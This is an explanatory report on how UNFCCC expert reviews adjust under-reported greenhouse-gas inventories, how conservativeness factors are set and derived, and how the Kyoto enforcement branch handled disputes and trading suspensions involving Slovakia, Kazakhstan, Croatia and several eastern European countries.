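The Paris Agreement has added to the review workload because nearly every country is a Party to it and has to submit a transparency report every two years. The first reports were due at the end of 2024 and the second are due at the end of 2026, so most of the first round of reviews falls in 2025 and 2026. If 190 countries reported on time, the secretariat would have to organise about 95 reviews a year, more than twice as many as when it reviewed only the inventories of industrialised countries. The real number is lower because some countries report late, and the poorest countries and small island states may report at their own discretion.

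Each Paris review also needs a wider range of experts. According to Gender Climate Tracker, a website that reproduces climate decisions, a team must include specialists in each significant inventory sector, in mitigation and support, and, where relevant, in forests and international carbon trading. These experts have their own training programme. Many of the countries under review are reporting in this detail for the first time, and reviewers probably need to ask more questions to understand their inventories.

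If a Paris team cannot agree on a finding, lead reviewers from other teams may help it reach consensus, though they may not see the confidential data. This could make reviews more consistent, but it takes more of the lead reviewers' time. The agreement that Paris reviewers sign mentions no fee but offers a letter of recognition on request, so the supply of reviewers depends largely on employers willing to lend staff.

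## How did Kyoto reviewers replace an underestimated figure?

If a government failed to fix a problem its Kyoto reviewers had pointed out, the reviewers could calculate the emissions themselves. Their figure, called an adjustment, then replaced the government's in the Kyoto accounts. Article 5, paragraph 2, of the Protocol requires countries to use methods the IPCC has accepted and provides for adjustments where they have not. The instructions for adjustments are in decision 20/CMP.1, which is printed in full in UNFCCC's report on the Montreal meeting.

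Negotiators drafted the principles for adjustments in 2001 and the technical guidance for most sectors in 2003, according to UNFCCC's *Completion of the technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments under Article 5* (2005). The guidance for forests and other land use came later because the IPCC didn't finish its own methods for them until November 2003.

The Parties intended adjustments to give countries a reason to submit complete and accurate inventories. An adjustment changed only the accounts, and the country still had to produce a proper estimate of its own.

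### When a team could adjust

The simplest case for an adjustment was a missing estimate. A review team could also adjust an estimate if the country had departed from the IPCC's guidance, for example by using an emission factor meant for a different kind of landfill. If the documentation was too poor for reviewers to tell how a country had arrived at a figure, they were to start the adjustment procedure, even if they did not know whether the figure was too high or too low.

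Reviewers compared the reported figure with their own estimate at the end, so they did not have to prove that it was too low before they started.

Some faults did not lead to an adjustment. If a country had put emissions in the wrong category but the total was still right, the team recommended moving them. A country could also leave out a store of carbon, such as the dead wood in its forests, if it had shown that the store was not losing carbon.

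### The timetable

Reviewers could calculate a replacement figure only after the government had had a chance to correct the problem. The UNFCCC's review guidelines set the time limits in weeks. The table converts them into dates for the 2008 inventory, the first of the commitment period, which was due on 15 April 2010.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Team sends the government a list of problems | 25 weeks from the due date | 7 October 2010 |
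| Government answers and, if asked, revises its estimates | 6 weeks | 18 November 2010 |
| Team calculates any adjustments and drafts its report | 8 weeks | 13 January 2011 |
| Government comments and accepts or rejects the adjustments | 4 weeks | 10 February 2011 |
| Team completes its report | 4 weeks | 10 March 2011 |

In its list of problems, the review team had to identify which ones would need an adjustment, explain why, and advise the government on how to fix them. If the government then sent an acceptable revised estimate, the team made no adjustment and used the country's own revised figure.

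Otherwise, the team calculated a replacement in consultation with the government and sent it the value, data, assumptions and method. If the government did not reply in time, silence counted as acceptance. If it rejected the adjustment, it had to say why, and the dispute went to the Compliance Committee.

The steps add up to 47 of the 52 weeks allowed for a review. Countries whose national language was not one of the UN's six official languages could get four more weeks to comment, leaving one week to spare. The next inventory was due on 15 April 2011, about five weeks after the last date in the table. A government that waited for the final report before acting would probably have submitted another inventory with the same gap.

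### Replacing only the faulty part

Often only one part of an estimate was at fault, either the activity data or the emission factor. Under the UNFCCC guidance, reviewers were to replace only that part and keep the rest of the country's work.

Suppose a country has a million dairy cows and reports 90,000 tonnes of methane from their digestion, or 90 kilograms per cow. The livestock census is sound, but nobody can explain where the 90 kilograms came from. The review team keeps the count of a million cows and replaces the 90 kilograms with the default emission factor, say 100 kilograms. It then multiplies that by 1.12, the conservativeness factor for this emission factor, and gets 112 kilograms per cow, or 112,000 tonnes in total.

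If the 90 kilograms were well documented and the census were the problem, the team would replace the herd count instead. Suppose international statistics put the herd at 1.05 million. The team would multiply that by the conservativeness factor for livestock numbers, which is only 1.02 because people can count cows fairly accurately, and then by the country's own 90 kilograms, for a total of about 96,400 tonnes.

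If both parts were faulty, the reviewers would estimate the emissions from scratch and apply a single conservativeness factor (again 1.12 for this category) to the result, rather than multiplying two factors together.

When a national model was too complicated for an outsider to replace one part of it, or the data for a narrow category did not exist, the team could work at a broader level, though this meant overriding some sound figures. Under the guidance, reviewers were to avoid this if they could.

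### Five ways to make a new estimate

The Parties gave reviewers five basic methods in order of preference:

1. Use the IPCC's Tier 1 default method.
2. Extend the country's own series of estimates from earlier years to the missing year.
3. Extend the series with the help of a "driver", a better-known quantity that rises and falls with the emissions, such as population, economic output or the number of wells drilled.
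4. Infer the emissions from another gas or category in the same inventory. For example, the methane from burning fuel can be estimated from the carbon dioxide.
5. Take the average emissions per unit of a driver in a group of similar countries, and multiply it by the driver in the country under review.

A worldwide default comes before the country's own history, even though that history could easily be closer to the truth. The advantage of a Tier 1 calculation is that anyone can repeat it, and two teams that use it for the same problem in different countries will treat those countries alike. The Parties wanted similar methods for similar problems, and they knew that reviewers would have little time. They made an exception for small gaps, where the guidance told reviewers to prefer a simple extrapolation if a country had a sound series with no more than two years missing.

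Some sectors also had their own rules. If reviewers needed to replace the total for carbon dioxide from burning fuel, they were to use the "reference approach", which starts from the amount of fuel supplied to the whole country. Governments usually know this amount better than how much fuel each industry burned. For farms, reviewers had to use the same livestock numbers for methane as for nitrous oxide. For industry, they had to avoid double counting, for instance of the lime used in making steel.

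Reviewers also had an order of preference for data. They started with figures from the country's own submission, or figures the government supplied during the review, unless those figures were the reason for the adjustment. They were not supposed to search at length for other national data or produce new data. If they needed other activity data, they used recommended international sources such as the International Energy Agency, then extrapolation, and finally figures from similar countries. For a replacement emission factor, they started with the IPCC's defaults, then used the factors the country had used in earlier years, and finally other countries' averages.

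The international sources were not fully independent of the countries under review, because one criterion for choosing them was that their numbers came originally from the countries themselves. A government that had missed some fuel imports in its own statistics would probably have sent the same low figure to the International Energy Agency, so the reviewers' replacement could repeat the error.

Comparisons with other countries had a different weakness. The team could compare the country under review only with similar countries whose figures for that category had passed review without an adjustment. Reviewed figures were always at least a year old, so the team also had to project them forward. The result of the fifth method therefore depended on the choice of countries, the choice of driver and the projection, and the team had to justify the first two in its report.

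### The conservativeness factor

These methods gave the team a central estimate, which might be too high or too low. To make it cautious, the team multiplied it by a number from a fixed table:

adjusted estimate = M × CF

M is the reviewers' central estimate, or the one component they have replaced. CF is the conservativeness factor. UNFCCC sorts all categories into five bands according to their uncertainty:

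| Uncertainty of the category | Value assigned to the band | Factor for base-year emissions | Factor for commitment-year emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The factors for the base year are below 1 because a country gained from a high base-year emissions figure. For carbon absorbed by forests and soils, the base-year and commitment-year columns are swapped. For example, if reviewers estimated that a country's managed forests had absorbed 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a commitment year, they would credit the country with 73,000.

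Reviewers took the factor for each category and gas from longer tables rather than choosing a band themselves. The tables give separate values for activity data, emission factors and whole estimates. For a commitment year, the factor is 1.06 for cement emissions and 1.37 for methane from oil and gas systems. If a category was not listed, they used the factor for a similar one.

UNFCCC took the uncertainties for the factor from the IPCC's guidance where it could and from expert judgement where it could not. The country's own stated uncertainty had no effect, so a government could not get a milder factor by claiming that its estimate was accurate to within 5 per cent.

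In the invented country with the leaking pipelines, the government reported total emissions of 1,000 units and left out 150 units of leaks. If reviewers noticed the gap and estimated the leaks perfectly, they would add 150 × 1.37, or 205.5 units. The country's recorded total would then be 1,205.5 units, though it had emitted 1,150. Reviewers also had to report by what percentage their adjustments had raised the total, because a country could lose its right to trade emissions if its adjustments were large or repeated.

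### Where the numbers come from

According to the UNFCCC, the factors are the 25th and 75th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The distribution never goes below zero and has a longer tail on the high side.

UNFCCC does not give a formula, but it is possible to reconstruct one that reproduces the whole table. Take the reviewers' estimate M as the median, so that the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. Let U be the uncertainty assigned to the band, written as a fraction, and let the top of the 95 per cent range be M × (1 + U). On the bell curve of logarithms, the top of that range is 1.96 standard deviations above the median, while the 75th percentile is only 0.6745 standard deviations above it. This gives:

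factor for a commitment year = (1 + U)^(0.6745 ÷ 1.96)

The exponent is about 0.344. For the widest band, U is 1.5, and 2.5^0.344 is 1.37. The results for the five bands, from narrowest to widest, are 1.024, 1.065, 1.123, 1.212 and 1.371, which round to the factors in the table. Dividing 1 by each result gives the 25th percentiles, 0.977, 0.939, 0.891, 0.825 and 0.730, which round to the base-year factors.

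At the 75th percentile, the true value still has a 25 per cent chance of being above the adjusted estimate, compared with 50 per cent without the factor. Kyoto's table is therefore much milder than the word "conservative" may suggest. To be nearly certain of avoiding an underestimate, the Parties could have used the top of the 95 per cent range, which would have made the factor for the widest band 2.5.

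Neeff (2021) writes that Kyoto's conservative approach greatly reduces the likelihood of overestimating emission reductions, but a single adjustment seems only to halve the chance of underestimating emissions. The chance that the total is too low falls further when a country has several adjustments, because their errors partly cancel. It is roughly one in ten for four independent adjustments of equal size in the 20 per cent band.

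On average, a country that left the estimate to the reviewers still had more emissions counted in its accounts than it had emitted. A log-normal distribution has a mean above its median because of its long upper tail, but in the widest band the mean is only about 1.12 × M, while 1.37 × M went into the accounts.

These odds depend on two assumptions that may be false. One is that M is the median. If the IPCC's default is much too low for a country, a margin of 21 or even 37 per cent may not make up for it. The other is that the category is in the right band. In the table, the nitrous oxide factor for nitrogen fertiliser is in the band from 50 to 100 per cent and has a conservativeness factor of 1.21. But the IPCC's 2006 range for that factor extends to three times the default. With a range that wide, the 75th percentile would be about 1.46 × M, and a figure of 1.21 × M would have about a 37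 per cent chance of being an underestimate.

The bands also mean that a small difference in uncertainty can change the factor. Categories with uncertainties of 31 and 50 per cent both get a factor of 1.12, but one with an uncertainty of 51 per cent gets 1.21. Since the top band has no upper limit, a category with an uncertainty of 300 per cent gets the same 1.37 as one with 110 per cent. The bands were rough, but reviewers and governments could look up the margin before the review started and had little to argue about.

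The Parties adopted all these factors for the first commitment period. For the second, countries moved to the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, whose default uncertainties sometimes differed, so the secretariat proposed new tables in a UNFCCC technical paper of November 2014. In December 2015, as UNFCCC records, the Parties kept decision 20/CMP.1 in force but revised the adjustment guidance. They also specified that adjustments did not apply to industrialised countries without a target for the second period.

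### Why figures could move in only one direction

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Suppose a country leaves its HFC emissions for 2008 blank. The reviewers estimate them at 100 kilotonnes (thousand tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent. They multiply this by 1.21, the factor for this category, so the accounts show 121 kilotonnes.

If the country had instead reported 130 kilotonnes using a method that broke the guidance, the reviewers' calculation would still give 121. But the UNFCCC guidance did not let an adjustment reduce reported emissions in a commitment year, so the reported figure would stand. The review report could still criticise the method.

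If the country had reported 110 kilotonnes using the same faulty method, the accounts would show 121, even though 110 is above the reviewers' central estimate. A country with a faulty method therefore had to report a figure that exceeded the central estimate by the full safety margin to avoid an adjustment.

In the base year, by contrast, an adjustment could only reduce emissions. If the country had reported 110 kilotonnes of HFCs for the base year without documenting the method, and the reviewers again estimated 100, they would multiply their estimate by 0.82 and enter 82. If it had reported 70, they would leave that figure unchanged.

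Together, the two kinds of adjustment could leave the country much worse off. Suppose it emitted 100 kilotonnes of HFCs every year and had a target of 92 per cent. A base-year figure of 82 instead of 100 would reduce its five-year budget by 82.8 kilotonnes (18 × 0.92 × 5). If it never produced an acceptable estimate for the commitment period, its accounts would also overstate its emissions by 21 kilotonnes in each of the five years, or 105 in total. The combined loss would be 187.8 kilotonnes, compared with actual emissions of 500 over the five years.

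The Parties mainly wanted to prevent underestimates, and a country that reported too much in a commitment year harmed only itself. The country also knew its own emissions better than the reviewers did. If it reported 130, a foreign team with a default factor and a few weeks to work had no strong reason to insist on a lower figure.

A rule that worked in both directions would also have been open to abuse. A government that suspected its HFC emissions were well above 121 kilotonnes could have documented them badly and received a lower figure from the adjustment than an honest inventory would have given. Under the one-way rule, an adjustment could never lower a country's total below what it had reported. But the rule did not fully remove the temptation, because the government could still leave the entry blank and hope that 121 kilotonnes was less than its true emissions.

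The rule biased the accounts because reviewers corrected errors in one direction and left many in the other. An adjusted inventory was therefore a less accurate measure of a country's emissions than the reviewers' central estimates would have been. For a scientist who wants to know how much HFC enters the atmosphere, the best figure is 100 kilotonnes, and 121 is too high. The Parties accepted this bias because they used adjusted figures only to account for emissions against targets. A country that disliked the result could submit a better estimate.

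People who pay for forest protection also do not want to buy emission cuts that never happened. Neeff notes that several leading carbon standards for REDD+, a scheme that rewards developing countries for keeping their forests, now also require conservative estimates. This can mean discounting the claimed reduction.

### When the table gave a bad answer

A fixed table will sometimes produce a badly wrong estimate. If a country had banned most uses of HFCs years earlier, a default based on other countries' use could be several times too high even before it was multiplied by 1.21. If air conditioning had suddenly become popular in a country, the same default could be far too low.

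Paragraph 57 of the UNFCCC guidance allowed a review team to use another approach if it believed, "exceptionally", that the standard calculation was not conservative or was overly conservative. The team had to explain its technical reasons in the review report.

The exception was easier to use against a country than for it. Reviewers had to believe that emissions were probably higher to go above the standard figure in a commitment year, but had to believe that they were much lower to go below it. In the HFC example, a team that thought the real figure was 125 kilotonnes could replace the 121, but a team that thought it was 115 could not, because 121 was only a little too high.

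This flexibility meant that one team might use paragraph 57 where another would have followed the table, and governments would notice. The Parties evidently saw this risk. In a separate decision in Montreal, they asked the lead reviewers to recommend a common approach to paragraph 57 and, if necessary, limits on the teams' freedom to use it. The lead reviewers could also propose changes to the table, but these needed the approval of the convention's scientific and technical advisory body, where governments made the final decision.

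The secretariat kept an archive of past adjustments so that review teams could see what others had done. If a country had the same problem two years running, the team was to use the same method again whenever possible. Each review report had to give the original estimate, the problem with it, the new estimate and the reasoning behind it. The report also had to describe how the new estimate was conservative, suggest how the country could solve the problem, and record whether the government had agreed.

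### How long an adjustment lasted

Adjustments normally applied only to the year under review. If a team reviewing the 2011 inventory discovered that a country had been using a bad emission factor since 2008, it could adjust 2011 but generally not 2008 to 2010. It could adjust those earlier years only if the country had submitted recalculated figures for them or had previously withheld the data as confidential. Otherwise, the error that earlier teams had missed stayed in the accounts for those years.

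A country could not replace an adjusted base-year figure once its emission budget was final, even if it had better data. The initial review was therefore risky for a badly prepared government, because a cautious base-year figure would reduce its budget for the whole commitment period.

For commitment years, a country had much longer to replace an adjusted figure. It could submit a revised estimate at any time up to its inventory for 2012, due in April 2014. A country that lost 21 kilotonnes to the HFC adjustment for 2008 therefore had about three years after the final review report to collect refrigerant sales data, make a proper estimate and ask for the adjustment to be removed. The new figure had to pass review like any other. If the reviewers rejected it and the government still disagreed, the Compliance Committee had to decide.

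## What happened when a country disputed the reviewers?

The Compliance Committee had two branches. The facilitative branch advised countries that were struggling to meet their obligations. The enforcement branch decided whether a disputed adjustment should stand and whether a country had broken a mandatory rule. Only the enforcement branch could bar a country from emissions trading.

The enforcement branch had ten members, each with an alternate. The Parties to the Kyoto Protocol elected one member from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states, two more from industrialised countries and two more from developing countries. Members served in a personal capacity and needed legal experience, but not experience of compiling inventories. They tried to reach consensus. If they couldn't, a decision needed the support of three-quarters of the members present, including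 a majority of those from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries.

According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012), too few members attended four of the branch's six meetings between November 2011 and October 2012, so the branch had to collect the missing votes electronically. The climate process paid travel costs for only some members. The Committee argued that members could not be fully independent without this funding, presumably because the others relied on their governments to pay.

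### From review report to ruling

Every case below began with a review report, which could contain a question of implementation (an unresolved breach of a mandatory rule), a disagreement over an adjustment, or both.

If a question of implementation affected a country's right to trade, the branch used an expedited procedure. It had two weeks for a preliminary examination, during which it could drop a question that was trivial, ill founded or poorly supported. If it went ahead, the country could send a written defence within four weeks and ask for a hearing, which was normally public. The branch then adopted a preliminary finding, and the country had another four weeks to respond before the final decision. For a disagreement over an adjustment, the only rules were that the branch had to decide within twelve weeks and could seek expert advice.

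A country that lost had three months to submit a plan for fixing the problem, and then had to report on its progress. If the fault affected its eligibility for Kyoto's three market mechanisms, the branch also suspended it from them. The first was emissions trading between governments. The second, joint implementation, let a country earn credits from projects that cut emissions in other industrialised countries. The third, the clean development mechanism, did the same for projects in developing countries.

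### When adjustments cost a country its right to trade

To use these mechanisms, a country needed a recorded emission budget, a working national system, a registry for its allowances and an acceptable yearly inventory, among other things. Under the Montreal decisions, a country became eligible 16 months after the report that set out its budget, unless the enforcement branch had found a fault. It then stayed eligible until the branch suspended it.

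Decision 15/CMP.1 lists the ways in which an inventory could fail the test. A country's inventory failed if:

- the country submitted it more than six weeks late;
- it left out a category that had made up 7 per cent or more of the country's emissions when last estimated;
- adjustments raised the total for any single year by more than 7 per cent;
- the percentages for all the years reviewed so far added up to more than 20;
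- reviewers calculated an adjustment three years running for the same key category, and that category made up at least 2 per cent of emissions.

A country could avoid the last of these if it had asked the facilitative branch for help with the problem before 2008 and was receiving that help.

The percentages compare the adjusted total with the one the country submitted, so the conservativeness factor also makes a country more likely to exceed the limits. If reviewers estimated that a country had left out emissions equal to 6 per cent of its submitted total, and the factor was 1.21, the adjustment would be 7.3 per cent and exceed the yearly limit. For the invented country with the leaking pipelines, the adjustment of 205.5 units on a submitted total of 1,000 is 20.6 per cent, which would by itself exceed both the yearly and the cumulative limit.

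Smaller gaps could persist for the whole period. A country with adjustments of 5 per cent every year would reach a total of exactly 20 after four years and lose its eligibility in the fifth. At 4 per cent a year it would never exceed either percentage limit, provided that the adjustments did not repeatedly apply to the same large category.

### Slovakia's fourteen adjustments

Slovakia was the first country to go to the enforcement branch with a disagreement over adjustments. A review team visited from 22 to 27 August 2011 and found that Slovakia had underestimated some of its emissions for 2008 and 2009. Slovakia sent revised estimates in October, but the team was not satisfied and recommended fourteen adjustments, nine for road transport and five for fluorinated gases. The secretariat received the review report on 8 May 2012, about three weeks after the one-year limit for a review.

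The fourteen adjustments were small. UNFCCC's *Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply Adjustments to Inventories* (2012) records that together they raised Slovakia's total for 2008 from 48.20 to 48.59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and its total for 2009 from 43.39 to 43.74 million, an increase of 0.8 per cent in each year. The two percentages add up to 1.6, far below the limit of 20, so the adjustments alone did not threaten Slovakia's right to trade.

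The nine transport adjustments covered carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide from various fuels. Slovakia had calculated these emissions with COPERT IV, a program that uses details such as the mix of vehicles on the road and how they are driven. The reviewers asked which values Slovakia had entered to get its emission factors but received no explanation. The adjustment guidance allowed them to replace the figures for that reason alone.

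The other five adjustments were for foam blowing, fire extinguishers, aerosols (including medical inhalers) and solvents. Slovakia had entered "NO" ("not occurring") for these, which amounts to claiming zero emissions. The reviewers found this hard to believe because most developed countries had such emissions, including neighbouring countries with similar economies.

Slovakia rejected all fourteen adjustments, and the enforcement branch heard the case in Bonn on 10 and 11 July 2012. Two experts from the UNFCCC roster advised the branch. UNFCCC's *Draft working arrangements relating to the consideration by the enforcement branch* (2013) mentions that one of them had been a lead reviewer on the team that made the disputed adjustments.

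At the hearing, Slovakia finally explained its transport model. The experts said the nine transport adjustments were no longer necessary, and the branch dropped them. Slovakia's own revised estimates went into the accounts.

On the fluorinated gases, Slovakia argued that the reviewers had ignored its national circumstances. The experts replied that reviewers could consider such circumstances if a country explained them adequately. Slovakia then accepted the five adjustments, so the branch had no dispute left to decide and applied them on 14 July.

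The experts told the branch that the adjustments were insignificant compared with Slovakia's total emissions, and that Slovakia could have avoided them by answering the reviewers' questions properly. The ruling came almost eleven months after the visit. The review took up most of that time, and the branch took less than nine weeks.

The reviewers had objected to a missing explanation, and nine of their adjustments were dropped after Slovakia provided it, so those nine should not be read as reviewer errors. The other five adjustments are harder to judge because the branch never ruled on whether Slovakia really had those emissions. A government that reports zero for a source has to show that the activity does not happen anywhere in the country, which can be difficult even when it is true.

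The former lead reviewer agreed to give up nine of the team's fourteen adjustments, though one might expect someone in that position to defend the team's work. This reflects well on the expert, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement can be trusted in general. The branch did at least have a second adviser from outside the team.

### Why Slovakia kept its right to trade

In the same report, the reviewers made a more serious charge, that Slovakia was failing to run its national system properly. They found that the inventory depended heavily on a few outside experts and their personal contacts for data. Not all of these experts were available when the team visited, and the permanent staff could not answer questions in their place. Slovakia had spent some of its limited money on a detailed uncertainty analysis while the compilers still had to reconcile their fuel data with the national statistics.

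The advisers told the enforcement branch that management was the core issue and that the adjustments were a symptom of it. Slovakia disagreed, saying that it had already fixed the problems or that they were trivial, and asked the branch to drop the matter or pass it to the facilitative branch. The enforcement branch refused because problems with mandatory requirements remained unresolved.

Even so, its ruling was mild. In UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2012), dated 17 August, the branch declared Slovakia in non-compliance and ordered it to submit a plan, but did not restrict its trading rights. It reasoned that Slovakia had a national system and that the system had suffered only a "partial operational impairment" during the review. The branch accepted Slovakia's plan in October but kept the case open until it could see a review of the 2012 inventory.

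### Gaps in the procedure

Slovakia's case also showed how little the negotiators had written down about disputes over adjustments. The rules gave the branch twelve weeks from the day it was informed of the disagreement in writing, but did not specify who should inform it. The secretariat had mentioned the disagreement in one sentence of a covering note. The rules for these disputes did not mention a written defence or a hearing either. The branch borrowed those steps from the expedited procedure, which it could justify because Slovakia also faced questions of implementation. If a country disputed an adjustment without facing any such question, the branch would have no procedure to borrow from.

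In March 2013, the enforcement branch's chairperson and vice-chairperson circulated a draft of more detailed arrangements. One option was to let the branch dismiss trivial disagreements after a preliminary examination, but they had dropped this idea by September. UNFCCC's *Proposed amendments to the rules of procedure* (2013) explains that only the enforcement branch could settle a disagreement over an adjustment, so if it declined to hear one, nobody would decide whether the adjustment applied.

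The proposed rule gave a country four weeks to send a written defence and ask for a hearing, which the branch had another four weeks to hold. The branch then had to rule within three weeks of the hearing, and no later than eleven weeks after notifying the country. The branch would issue no preliminary finding, because a second round of arguments would not fit into twelve weeks. A country could end the dispute at any point by accepting the adjustments, as Slovakia had done.

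When Slovakia produced new evidence at the hearing, there was no review team to send it to. Under the review guidelines, a team's work ended when the secretariat published its report, and the branch then considered the team dissolved. The March draft suggested inviting individuals instead: a lead reviewer from the old team, its specialist for the disputed sector, and another specialist who had not been on the team.

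### Kazakhstan's missing coal

The new rule was in force by the time the branch considered Kazakhstan in 2019. This dispute was about far more emissions than Slovakia's.

Kazakhstan had no target in the first commitment period but accepted one for the second, which began in 2013. A review team that visited Astana in September 2017 recommended fourteen adjustments, and Kazakhstan contested only one, which concerned coking coal, the coal that steelmakers turn into coke for their furnaces. The reviewers calculated that the estimates for 2015 left out coking coal with an energy content of about 270 petajoules.

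UNFCCC's *Preliminary Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply an Adjustment to Inventories* (2019) gives the effect of the coking coal adjustment on Kazakhstan's total emissions:

| Year | Submitted total (million tonnes) | Adjustment (million tonnes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 309.1 | 18.1 | 5.8% |
| 2014 | 314.8 | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 2015 | 298.1 | 8.9 | 3.0% |

The three adjustments total 55 million tonnes, more than Slovakia emitted in all of 2008. The 2014 adjustment exceeded the yearly limit of 7 per cent, and the three percentages sum to 17.8, not counting the thirteen adjustments that Kazakhstan had accepted.

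When the reviewers raised the problem, Kazakhstan revised its coal consumption for 2015 to 236 petajoules. It did not say whether 74 of those petajoules had been counted as fuel in the emission estimates or used for something else, and it sent nothing new for 2013 or 2014. It also used unusually low values for the coal's energy content (24.01 terajoules per thousand tonnes) and carbon content (24.89 tonnes per terajoule), which together give about 598 tonnes of carbon per thousand tonnes of coal. The IPCC's 2006 defaults, 28.2 and 25.8, give 728. Kazakhstan's official handbook listed the country's values without a source.

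Kazakhstan had some reasonable objections. It pointed out that coal made into coke should not count as burned fuel, because the IPCC's guidelines put its emissions under industrial processes. It also argued that the adjustments could not be realistic, since they rose and fell sharply from year to year while steel production did not.

The branch's two advisers, one of whom had again served on the review team, replied to the second point that the adjustments measured only the emissions missing from the inventory. If a country emits 100 units every year but reports 94, 91 and 97, the missing amounts are 6, 9 and 3, even though its real emissions have not changed. On the first point, Kazakhstan's data did not let anyone trace how much of the coal had become coke and where its emissions appeared.

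Kazakhstan also said that its later inventories had corrected the coal figures for 2014 and 2015. As in the first period, it could still submit a revised estimate for review, in this case until its 2022 submission.

On 30 April 2019, the branch decided to apply the adjustment in full, subject to confirmation in a final decision. The branch had taken about ten weeks, but the review before that had taken much longer. The secretariat received the team's report in February 2019, seventeen months after the visit and almost two years after the inventory was due.

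The branch also found Kazakhstan ineligible for the market mechanisms, for reasons unrelated to the coal. UNFCCC's *Preliminary Finding on Questions of Implementation with Respect to Kazakhstan* (2019) lists a weak national system, no registry that met Kyoto's requirements, and missing reports on land use and on allowances. Kazakhstan did not ask for a hearing on these points. It told the branch that a new environmental code, due in 2020, should solve some of the problems between its agencies.

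The suspension probably had little effect on Kazakhstan. The targets for the second period were in the Doha Amendment of 2012, which Kazakhstan had not ratified and did not plan to in the next few years. It had built a registry only for domestic trading.

The branch confirmed its finding of non-compliance on 26 June 2019, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on the Review and Assessment of the Plan* (2020). It did not rule on Kazakhstan's plan until 28 July 2020. Five weeks later, the secretariat received new questions of implementation from the review of Kazakhstan's 2019 inventory. UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2021) declared the country in non-compliance for a second time on 13 January 2021, two weeks after the commitment period had ended.

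### Five countries with weak national systems

The branch imposed most of its suspensions because the institutions that compiled a country's inventory did not meet the requirements, not because of a disputed estimate. It suspended Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania for this reason. In Greece, inventory work had faltered while the government was moving it from one technical team to another.

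| Country | Lost eligibility | Regained eligibility | Time suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 months |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | 10½ months |
| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months |

The four eastern European countries had reason to seek reinstatement quickly, because their emissions had fallen steeply when their old industries collapsed in the 1990s and they had spare allowances to sell. The timing of reinstatement mattered enough for the branch to record it to the second. Ukraine, for example, was eligible again from 15:32:22 Greenwich Mean Time on 9 March 2012.

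Under the Montreal rules, a country suspended for a faulty national system could still issue and sell credits from joint implementation projects, but it could no longer verify the emission cuts itself and needed an international committee to supervise the checking.

To be reinstated, a country had to submit a plan, carry it out and persuade the branch that the system now worked. The last step caused most of the delay. Romania had an approved plan by mid-November 2011, applied for reinstatement in March 2012 and then waited almost four months for an answer.

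Ukraine asked to be reinstated in January 2012, before it had carried out all the measures in its plan. The branch praised its progress, put off the decision and reinstated Ukraine a month later. It helped that the latest review of Ukraine's inventory had raised no question of implementation.

In July 2012, however, the branch turned down Lithuania's request because the question about its system was still open, and decided to wait for another visit by reviewers. A team visited in late September, its report came out on 11 October, and Lithuania was allowed back into the market on 24 October. So the length of a country's suspension depended partly on how quickly the secretariat could organise a review.

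The difference between these countries and Slovakia is hard to define. Slovakia's reviewers had listed seven functions that its national system did not fully perform, yet Slovakia never lost its right to trade. The branch distinguished between having no adequate system and having one that worked badly for a while, but two careful panels could easily disagree about which of these described a particular country.

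### Croatia's extra 3.5 million tonnes

Croatia was suspended for longer than any of the five, from November 2009 to February 2012, over a point of treaty law.

Croatia was part of Yugoslavia in 1990, and much of its electricity came from power stations in other Yugoslav republics. Only 27 per cent of the electricity it used came from fossil-fuelled plants on its own territory. Its emissions figure for 1990, about 31.7 million tonnes, therefore left out some of the emissions from generating its electricity. In 2006, the parties to the UN climate convention allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to that figure for its commitments under the convention.

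Croatia used the higher figure for Kyoto as well. Its target was 95 per cent of base-year emissions, so the extra 3.5 million tonnes would have added 16.6 million tonnes to its five-year budget (3.5 × 0.95 × 5).

The dispute reached the branch after inventory experts reviewed Croatia's initial report and questioned whether the country had calculated its emission budget correctly. The answer depended on whether a decision by the parties to one treaty also applied under another treaty with nearly the same members. Nobody disputed what Croatia's own power stations had emitted in 1990, so a better emission factor could not have settled the question.

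The enforcement branch held that the Kyoto Protocol let former communist countries choose a different base year but did not let them add tonnes to the emissions total for their existing one. It also held that the convention's governing conference could not decide matters for the protocol's, because the two were legally distinct.

Croatia lodged an appeal on 14 January 2010. Its arguments are in UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010). Croatia wrote that Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had received special treatment for their base years under the convention, and that Kyoto's reviewers had accepted this without objection. It also said that without the extra tonnes, its electricity supply would fall back to its 1974 level.

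The comparison with other countries had some merit, but those countries had chosen different base years, which the Protocol expressly allowed. The branch also said that it had no mandate to judge whether the review rules treated all countries equally, which left Kyoto's Parties as a whole to consider Croatia's complaint about fairness.

The appeal went to the same Parties and was unlikely to succeed. A country could appeal only if it claimed that the branch had denied it due process, but much of Croatia's appeal was about how to interpret the treaty. Three-quarters of the Parties present and voting had to agree to override a decision, and even then the case went back to the branch. Croatia's suspension stayed in place during the appeal.

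In December 2011, Croatia finally told the branch that it accepted the budget the review team had calculated, which excluded the 3.5 million tonnes. The branch reinstated Croatia on 8 February 2012.

### How often the numbers were large

Apart from Kazakhstan, none of these countries got into trouble because reviewers had found a large quantity of unreported emissions. Slovakia's adjustments came to less than 1 per cent. The five countries suspended for weak national systems had failed to show that they could produce reliable figures, and Croatia had openly made an unusual legal claim. Kazakhstan's dispute involved a large quantity of emissions from coal, but it was also about records that the government could not supply.

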